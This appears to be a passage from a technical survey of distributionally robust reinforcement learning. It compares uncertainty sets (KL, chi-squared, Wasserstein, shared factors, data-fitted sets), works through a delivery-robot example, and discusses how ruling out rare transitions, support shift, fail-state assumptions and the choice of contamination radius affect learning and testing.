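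According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), chi-squared sets never make learning easier than in the ordinary problem. The known upper and lower bounds match when the radius is below about (1−γ)² or above about 1, but not in between. *ORVIT* (2025) shows that an agent can achieve similar rates for chi-squared and KL sets while learning by acting in the environment, without a generative model.

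For KL sets, the number of samples required can also depend on p_min, the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model. The earliest bounds contained a factor that grows exponentially with the effective horizon and is about 10⁴³ for γ = 0.99. Later bounds removed that factor, and the 2026 bounds are tighter than those. The table gives the best lower and upper bounds as multiples of the ordinary sample requirement for γ = 0.99 and a radius of 0.1, ignoring constants.

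| Set | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chi-squared | 11 | 33 |
| KL, p_min = 0.1 | 11 | 35 |
| KL, p_min = 0.001 | 11 | 350 |

For p_min = 0.1, the previous best upper bound for KL was about 1,000 times the ordinary requirement. Because a gap remains at small p_min, nobody yet knows how much rare transitions raise the requirement.

Once the KL radius reaches log(1/p_min), the adversary can make any nominally possible next state certain. The agent then only has to know which next states are possible, so the number of samples required drops to the order of SA/p_min and no longer depends on ε. At this radius, the KL set behaves like contamination with R = 1 and q limited to the next states that are nominally possible under the chosen action.

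### Wasserstein distance

The measures so far do not depend on how far apart the states are. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. In the robot example, suppose the dock and the hallway are 1 metre apart, the stairwell is 20 metres from both, and the adversary can move probability by at most 0.2 metres on average.

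The adversary compares how much each move makes the robot lose per metre. Moving probability from the dock to the hallway makes it lose 5 per metre. Moving it from the dock to the stairwell makes it lose 110 over 20 metres, or 5.5 per metre, so the adversary uses its whole budget of 0.2 on the stairwell. It can move a probability of 0.2/20 = 0.01, and the worst case is 9.5 − 1.1 = 8.4. Without the stairwell, it would move 0.2 to the hallway, for a worst case of 8.5.

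The result is much milder than under total variation, but the long jump is still possible. At this budget, the hallway would be the better target if the stairwell were 25 metres away. If the stairwell were 20 metres away and worth −1,000, moving the same 1% of probability there would lower the worst case to −0.6. At any finite distance, a state with a low enough value becomes the adversary's best target.

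The agent has a reason to stay away from a hazard if the adversary's budget limits the probability moved multiplied by the distance it moves. With a budget of 0.2, the adversary can move 10% of the probability to a disaster 2 metres from the nominal next state, but only 1% to one 20 metres away. Under R-contamination, it can move the same share however far away the disaster is.

*Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version, which raises the distances to a power, averages them and takes the corresponding root. With squared distances and the same budget of 0.2, the average squared distance may not exceed 0.04. Each unit of probability moved to the stairwell now adds 400 to that average, and each unit moved to the hallway adds 1, so the adversary moves 0.04 to the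 hallway, and the worst case is 9.3. Higher powers reduce the probability that the adversary can move a long way, but no finite power reduces it to zero.

To forbid long moves, the designer has to limit the distance of every move. If each contaminated outcome may land at most 1 metre from where it would have landed anyway, contamination with R = 0.1 gives 0.9 × 9.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.05, however bad the stairwell is. Setting the distance between two states to infinity bans moves between them. This is useful in a maze, where two cells on opposite sides of a wall are close in a straight line but many steps apart.

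With finitely many states, the adversary's problem is a linear program that decides how much probability to move from each nominal next state to every other state. With three nominal next states and 1,000 states in total, it has 3,000 variables for a single state and action. The dual form replaces them with one price λ per unit of distance, where ρ is the budget and d the distance:

max over λ ≥ 0 of [ Σ p̄(s'|s,a) min over y of ( V(y) + λ d(s',y) ) − λρ ]

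With a penalty of 5.5 per unit of distance, the adversary in the example gains nothing by moving probability, and the formula again gives 9.5 − 1.1 = 8.4. The inner minimum is still taken over all states. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust MDP* (2020) reports tests with 30 states and 30 actions. The average solution time rose from 1.6 seconds when the set was built from 5 transition tables to 120.2 seconds when it was built from 70.

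### Shared factors and physical parameters

A distance treats each transition distribution as a separate list of numbers, but errors in a model often have a common cause. A patient's genetics, for instance, may affect how a disease progresses at every stage. Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, represent such links with factors w₁ to w_r, each of which is a distribution over next states:

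p(s'|s,a) = Σ u_i(s,a) w_i(s'), summing over factors i

The designer fixes the weights u_i(s,a), and the adversary chooses each factor from its own set. Because one factor can appear in many states, a change that harms the agent in one state may help it in another. In the scenario mixtures of Li, Hu and colleagues, by contrast, the distributions are fixed and the adversary chooses the weights.

If the adversary chooses the factors independently of each other, the robust Bellman equation needs only one minimisation per factor, and some optimal policy is deterministic. Goyal and Grand-Clément tested the model on a machine that wears out over eight stages and that the operator can send for repair. They used 12 factors for 20 transition distributions and scaled rewards so that the ordinary policy earned 100 in the nominal model. In the comparison set, the adversary chooses separately in each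 state. The table shows the results when each probability could change by up to 0.09.

| Policy | Nominal reward | Worst case in its own set |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, shared factors | 100 | 90.0 |
| Robust, separate states | 97.8 | 86.6 |

The ordinary policy was already the best for the factor set. For the other set, the robust policy lowered the nominal reward by 2.2 and raised the worst case by 1.2, from 85.5. Neither set contains the other, so part of the difference may come from their sizes rather than the links between states.

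Shared factors alone don't prevent the adversary from adding transitions to new states. In the machine experiment, each factor could put some probability on any state. To keep death permanent in a second experiment, on medical treatment, Goyal and Grand-Clément gave that state its own factor and allowed no uncertainty in it.

If the designer is uncertain about a physical parameter such as friction or mass, or about average demand, the designer can tighten the set by including only the transitions that the simulator produces for plausible values of that parameter. In the robot example, suppose the floor's friction determines the chance of ending up in the hallway, and that chance lies between 0.05 and 0.2. The worst case is then 9, and it doesn't involve the stairwell because the robot can't end up there at any level of friction. *Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Adversarial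 Auxiliary Model* (2024) combines this idea with a distance by restricting its KL set to models that a chosen parametric family can represent.

If one parameter value has to hold in every state, the set is not rectangular, and the robust Bellman equation no longer gives the exact worst case. The designer can restore rectangularity by letting the parameter differ between states and actions. The floor may then be slippery wherever that most lowers the robot's return, but transitions that no parameter value allows, such as a jump, remain impossible.

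### Sets fitted to data

The radius of a distance set often comes from statistics. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, describe the usual method, which makes each set large enough to contain the true distribution with high confidence. For n observed transitions from a state and action, a standard inequality limits the sum of absolute differences to

√( (2/n) log( SA·2^S/δ ) )

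where 1−δ is now the confidence. With three states, one action and ten observations, 90% confidence requires a limit of 1.05, so the adversary can move 52% of the probability. To reduce this to 10%, the designer needs 274 observations. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 95% confidence, it takes about 35,000 observations for every state and action.

A Bayesian designer starts with a prior distribution over transition probabilities and updates it with the data. Petrik and Russell's first method, BCI, centres the set on the mean of the updated distribution and chooses the smallest radius that gives the required confidence. The prior can contain a physical model. In one test, where customer demand followed a normal distribution with an unknown mean and the prior described that mean, BCI gave much tighter guarantees than the standard inequality. On RiverSwim, a standard test problem in which an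 agent swims against a current, they used a prior without such knowledge, and BCI improved the guarantees only slightly.

Their second method, RSVF, drops the requirement that the set contain the true distribution. To guarantee one policy's return, the worst-case expected value over the set only has to be no higher than the true one for that policy's value function. RSVF repeatedly builds the smallest sets that meet this condition for the value functions it has found so far, solves the robust problem, and adds the resulting value function to the list. It stops when the sets also meet the condition for the newest value function. Petrik and Russell don't prove that it always stops, so the algorithm can fall back on BCI.

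One test used a single transition with five possible next states, 200 simulated data sets and a target of 95% confidence. RSVF's guarantee failed about 5% of the time, as intended. The guarantees from BCI and the standard inequality never failed, so both methods were more cautious than the target required. On RiverSwim and a model of population growth, RSVF gave tighter guarantees than BCI, but its guarantees never failed either, so it was still too cautious over many steps.

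Fitting a set to data doesn't by itself rule out impossible jumps. Each of these sets is a total variation ball over all states, so the adversary can move probability to the stairwell whenever the radius is positive. The prior may also give the stairwell some probability. Suppose the robot has observed the dock nine times and the hallway once. A uniform prior adds one imaginary observation of each state, which gives the stairwell a probability of 1/13 and lowers the centre's expected value from 9.5 to 0.77. With 90 observations of the dock and 10 of the hallway, the expected value is 8.40. For a fairer comparison, Petrik and Russell modified the standard inequality to treat transitions missing from the data as impossible. A designer who knows which transitions are impossible can build this into the prior instead.

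The final table gives the worst-case value in the robot example, where the nominal value is 9.5. The radius or R is 0.1, except for the Wasserstein budget, which is 0.2.

| Set | States the adversary can reach | Worst case | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-contamination | Any | −1.45 | One search for the lowest value, shared by all states and actions |
| Total variation | Any | −1.5 | The same search, plus sorting each action's next states by value |
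| Total variation with a list | Listed next states | 9 | Sorting the listed states |
| Trimming | Nominal next states | 9.44 | Sorting |
| KL | Nominal next states | 8.72 | Search over one number |
| Chi-squared | Nominal next states | 9.03 | Search over one number |
| Wasserstein | Any, at a price that rises with distance | 8.4 | Linear program, or a search over one price with a minimum over all states |
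| Shared factors | Any that the factors' own sets allow | Depends on the factors | One minimisation per factor |
| Physical parameter | Any that a permitted value can produce | 9 | Search over parameter values; hard in general if one value must hold everywhere |
| Bayesian | Any, unless the designer excludes some | Depends on prior and data | Sampling to find the radius, then as for total variation |

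## What is lost when transitions are ruled out

Narrower uncertainty sets improve the delivery robot's worst case mainly by excluding the stairwell. They exclude it because the robot never goes there in the simulator. If the robot can end up there in practice, the worst-case guarantee no longer holds, and the robot may never have learned what to do at the bottom.

### Faults that simulators leave out

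A state usually describes more than a position, so it can change abruptly even when the agent can't move far in one step. A drone's state may include which motors work, the remaining charge and the control software's mode. A motor failure changes this state abruptly without moving the drone, and a simulator without motor failures never makes that transition. A software restart can return the controller to its initial mode from any other mode. The recorded position can jump too. A drone that flies at 10 metres per second and chooses an action every tenth of a second moves about a metre per step. If its controller freezes for two seconds while the drone keeps flying, the next position it records is 20 metres away.

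*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a set of test tasks for robust reinforcement learning, also mentions accidental malfunctions, human intervention and malicious attacks. Designers often leave such events out of a simulator because they don't know how to model them, so their absence doesn't show that they are impossible.

Hwang and Hong respond to part of this objection by saying that the adjacent set becomes the original one if any state can follow any other. This is true only if those transitions already occur in the training environment. If they first occur after deployment, the neighbouring sets don't include them.

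The reported value can be far too high if a transition that was ruled out can actually occur. In the two-state disaster example, the safe state's only neighbour is itself, so adjacent contamination gives it a value of 100 for every R. If an omitted fault causes the disaster on 1% of steps, the true value is −4,925.

The agent may also plan too far ahead. Suppose it can take a reward of 1 now, which ends the episode, or walk down a corridor for a reward of 10 after 30 steps, with γ = 0.99. Each cell in the corridor has only the next cell as a neighbour, so under adjacent contamination with R = 0.1, the adversary can interfere only at the start, and the walk is worth 6.7. If an omitted fault ends the episode at 10% of steps, the walk is worth 0.31. An agent trained under unrestricted contamination would correctly take the immediate reward.

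### How long a rare transition can stay hidden

Even when the training environment contains a rare transition, the agent may not encounter it. If the transition has probability p, the chance of missing it in n visits is (1−p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01, this chance falls below 5% after 299 visits. For small p in general, getting below 5% takes about 3/p visits.

Suppose a task has 1,000 states and 10 actions, and each of the 10,000 state-action pairs has one such outcome. After 299 visits to each pair, or about 3 million transitions, the agent would still miss about 500 of these outcomes. It would need about 1,200 visits to each pair, or 12 million transitions, to be 95% sure of seeing them all.

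These figures are for an agent that visits all pairs equally often. ARQ-Learning chooses actions with the policy it is still learning, so it returns less often to states that look dangerous. If it visits a pair once in 1,000 steps, 299 visits take about 299,000 steps. Hwang and Hong expect the record of neighbours to contain the worst one with high probability, but their deterministic grid experiments hardly test this.

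A designer can conclude only so much from never having seen an event. After 300 visits without a fall, the probability of a fall could still be as high as 1% at the 95% confidence level. If the simulator leaves out a fault, no number of simulated visits will reveal it.

### States that training never reaches

If these transitions stay in the uncertainty set, the policy must also choose well in the states the agent could reach after a jump. Grand-Clément notes that in an ordinary MDP, a policy can be optimal for a given starting state even if it chooses badly in states it never visits. When an adversary can send the agent to those states, the bad choices can lower the policy's worst-case return.

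Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) prove in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* that this can make learning impossible. Their example has a good state with a reward of 1 per step, a bad state with no reward, and episodes of three steps. The agent starts in the good state, and in training it always stays there. From the bad state, one action leads back to the good state with probability p and the other with a lower probability q. Two versions of the environment differ only in which action has probability p.

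The uncertainty set is a total variation ball of radius ρ, so the adversary can move the agent to the bad state with probability ρ. The agent never sees this state in training, so its data are identical in both versions of the problem. With p = 0.9 and q = ρ = 0.1, the best policy has a worst-case value of 2.79, and one that takes the wrong action in the bad state has 2.71. No algorithm can do better in both versions than choosing that action at random, which loses 0.04 per episode on average. This adds up to 40,000 over a million episodes, whereas in an ordinary problem the loss per episode shrinks towards zero as the agent learns.

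Lu and colleagues call this the curse of support shift. Although they prove it for total variation, the example works for R-contamination too. With R = 0.1, the wrong action loses 0.072 per episode instead of 0.08. The example doesn't contradict Wang and Zou's convergence proof for robust Q-learning, because they assume that the agent keeps visiting every state and action in training.

Adjacent contamination removes the problem in this example, since the good state's only neighbour is itself. The agent no longer has to learn about the bad state, but it is unprepared if it ends up there.

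The problem returns if the good state leads to the bad one with a very small probability. Lu and colleagues set this probability to 2⁻ᴴ, where H is the length of an episode, so it is about one in a billion for H = 30. The adjacent adversary can raise it to R because the bad state is now a neighbour of the good one, but the agent would need about a billion steps in the good state to see the bad one once.

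The difficulty depends on how the agent collects data. If a simulator can start in any chosen state, the agent can try both actions in the bad state. Recorded data are also enough if they cover the states that matter after deployment. A designer who wants to prepare for a fault can therefore start some training episodes in the state the fault would cause, as long as the simulator can represent it.

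### Assuming that nothing is left to lose

Lu and colleagues also identify a class of problems that an agent can solve without such resets. They assume that rewards are never negative and that the lowest optimal worst-case value of any state is zero, a condition they call vanishing minimal value. Every policy then has a worst-case value of zero from the worst state, so a wrong action there does not reduce that value. The min V term in the formula for total variation also disappears, and the rest depends only on the nominal next states.

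A fail state satisfies the condition, but other states can too. For example, a state may give no reward and lead to a rewarding state with probability ρ. The adversary can remove that transition, so the state's worst-case value is zero even though the agent could reach the rewarding state in the nominal environment.

Under this condition, their algorithm OPROVI-TV finds a policy within ε of the optimum in on the order of min(H, 1/ρ) × H²SA/ε² episodes, for S states and A actions. It keeps upper and lower estimates of each value and explores by favouring actions with high upper estimates. For H = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the bound is a tenth of the one for ordinary learning. In a July 2026 revision, they apply the method to inventory management, using a model with an emergency state that the system cannot leave.

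A designer can always make the condition hold by adding a fail state with value zero. Lu and colleagues point out that this doesn't change an ordinary problem, since the agent never goes there. It does change a robust one. In the example above, the adversary would send the agent to the fail state instead of the bad one, lowering the worst-case value from 2.79 to 2.71. The agent would then have no reason to learn how to recover from the bad state. The assumption suits faults after which the agent can do nothing more, such as the destruction of a robot, but agents can recover from many faults.

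Several later papers keep the assumption. *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) uses it for games between agents. *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* (2026) gives a short proof for total variation sets with a fail state. The proof takes any distribution in the set and moves all probability outside the nominal next states to the fail state. The new distribution is no further from the nominal one than the original was, and it is no better for the agent. If the fail state is a nominal next state, the adversary can therefore do just as much harm within the nominal support.

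*Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) proves that when several agents learn together, the unavoidable loss can depend on the number of joint actions even without support shift, if the game is long enough. For example, five agents with 10 actions each have 100,000 joint actions.

### Measuring how far deployment differs from training

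He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, drop the fail state and measure the difficulty instead. For each policy, step and state, they divide the probability of being in that state at that step in the worst-case environment by the same probability in the training environment. The largest of these ratios is the supremal visitation ratio, which is 1 when the two environments are the same.

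The ORBIT algorithm estimates the transitions, solves the robust Bellman equation and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. Its upper bound on the number of episodes needed is proportional to the ratio, and a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid this dependence in general. In the paper's hardest examples, the ratio is 2²ᴬ for A actions, which is about a million for 10 actions.

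The result covers total variation, KL and chi-squared sets. KL and chi-squared sets rule out new next states, but that isn't enough to make learning easy, because the adversary can still make a rare state common. For the same reason, Dong and colleagues could not avoid the problem by assuming that training can reach every state from every other state. They had claimed an efficient algorithm for total variation sets, but Lu and colleagues report errors in the proofs, as do He and colleagues.

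A large ratio doesn't always make a problem hard, because it compares the two environments under the same policy, and the agent can explore with a different one. In the earlier cliff example, a policy that always walks from x to the goal never falls in training, but a total variation adversary can push it over the edge, so the ratio is infinite. The agent can still learn about the cliff by stepping over the edge on purpose. Learning is hard when the adversary can push the agent into a state that no action reaches with reasonable probability in training.

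In a small test problem, He and colleagues made an important state rarer in training and found that the learned policy fell further short of the optimum. On FrozenLake, their robust policies beat the non-robust one in most of the perturbed environments.

### Tests that match the method

Experiments with contamination sets rarely test transitions missing from training. Hwang and Hong test with action noise, but random actions lead only to neighbouring states, so the transitions in these tests satisfy their own assumptions whenever R is at least the probability of a random action. They add that a wrong observation can have a similar effect because it may lead the agent to choose the wrong action.

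Wang and Zou used uniformly random next states, which the unrestricted set allows, but only during training. They tested the policies under jumps to the worst state only in their comparison with RARL.

The table shows which disturbances lie in each set when R is at least p and below 1.

| Disturbance after deployment | Unrestricted contamination | Adjacent contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Random action with probability p | Yes | Yes |
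| Uniformly random next state with probability p | Yes | Only if every state is a neighbour |
| Jump to the lowest-value state with probability p | Yes | Only if that state is a neighbour |
| Different mass or friction that changes the next state in a deterministic simulator | No | No |

The last row matters because researchers often test with changed physical parameters. In both sets, the nominal next state keeps a probability of at least 1−R. If a heavier robot always ends up a centimetre short of where the simulator puts it, the nominal next state has probability zero, so the change falls outside both sets. The worst-case guarantee therefore can't explain why Hwang and Hong's agents do better under such changes.

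A crossed test would train an agent with each set and test both agents under both kinds of disturbance. The earlier cliff example shows how much the kind of disturbance can matter. In one environment, 10% of transitions lead to the cliff from anywhere, while in the other, 10% lead to the worst neighbour.

| Training set | Route | Value with jumps to the cliff | Value with pushes to the worst neighbour |
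|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Short | −18.1 | −10 |
| Adjacent | Long | −24.7 | −3.4 |

Each agent falls about 6.6 short of the other in the environment it didn't train for, so a comparison in only one environment mostly reflects which assumption the experimenter made.

Gu and colleagues criticise this practice more generally, writing that researchers often evaluate robust policies in "one-off environments" that can be too closely fitted to the method. Their benchmark has more than 60 tasks and can disturb the agent's observations, its actions and how the environment responds. The disturbances can be random or adversarial, affect the robot or its surroundings, and occur at every step or less often. In one task, a second robot arm tries to stop the first from opening a door. The benchmark can also give a large language model a description of the task and have it choose the disturbance.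 Standard and robust methods often did poorly even when only one part of the interaction was disturbed.

The benchmark makes a crossed test easier, but its example environments mostly change factors such as mass, body length and wind. To compare the two contamination sets directly, an experimenter would also have to move the robot to a distant state or put it in a failed state.

### Choosing R and the permitted destinations

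Most papers take the size of the uncertainty set as given. Wang and Zou assume R is known, and Hwang and Hong treat it as a hyperparameter and report results for two values. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* starts from a prescribed set, and ORBIT takes the radius as an input.

R is a probability per step, so a designer has to convert rates measured per hour or per mission. If a robot has one serious incident per 1,000 hours and acts ten times a second, R is about 3 in 100 million. The R of 0.1 that Tessler and colleagues used for most of their simulated robots would mean one incident per second at ten steps per second. Values that large can't represent rare faults and work more like a general margin for model errors, which the experimenter adjusts until the policy performs well.

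A record without jumps doesn't justify setting R to zero. After 100,000 steps without one, R could still be as high as about 0.00003 at 95% confidence, which would lower the safe state's value from 100 to 70 in the two-state disaster example. The estimate also assumes that conditions after deployment resemble those in the record, and an attacker may deliberately make them differ.

*An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization* (2026) suggests choosing the smallest set that contains all observed data. For contamination, this means setting R to the largest value of 1 − p(s')/p̄(s'|s,a) over all observed environments and all transitions that are possible in the simulator. This rule can give a larger R for a better environment. Suppose the delivery robot's simulator leads to the dock with probability 0.9 and to the hallway with probability 0.1. An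 environment with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 requires R = 0.11. A better environment, with 0.95 and 0.05, requires R = 0.5 because the probability of the hallway has halved, even though the designer doesn't need to protect the robot against that change.

The same paper also suggests choosing R so that the worst case still meets a target. In the disaster example, a designer who needs a value of at least 50 can tolerate about one jump in 20,000 steps. Engineers can compare this limit with what they know about faults, even if they can't estimate R precisely.

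**Separate shares for pushes and jumps.** Engineering knowledge is most useful for choosing destinations. A designer can list the states F that known faults could cause, such as a restarted controller or a failed motor, and give them a separate share of the probability:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ(1−R₁−R₂) Σ p̄(s'|s,a)V(s') + γR₁ min over N(s) of V + γR₂ min over F of V ]

Here R₁ covers frequent pushes to neighbours and R₂ covers rare faults. In the cliff example, F contains only the cliff. With R₁ = 0.1 and R₂ = 0.001, the short route is worth −10.2 and the long route −3.7. The agent still avoids the edge, and the reported value includes the risk of a distant jump.

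If F is the same everywhere and no state is exempt, the last term only shortens the horizon, as under unrestricted contamination. The agent then behaves as it would under adjacent contamination with discount factor γ(1−R₂). If some faults are possible only in certain states, the designer can let F depend on s, which gives the agent a reason to avoid those states. In either case, some training episodes should start in the fault states so that the agent learns to recover.

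**Held-out environments.** A designer can also train policies with several values of R₁ and R₂ and choose the policy that performs best in held-out environments. This works for common disturbances, but if none of those environments includes a distant jump, the designer will tend to choose a policy trained with R₂ = 0.

Random testing may also miss faults that the environments do contain. A fault that occurs in one episode out of 1,000 would have a 61% chance of never appearing in the 500 tests that Hwang and Hong ran for each algorithm. To find out how a policy performs under such a fault, the designer has to trigger it deliberately.
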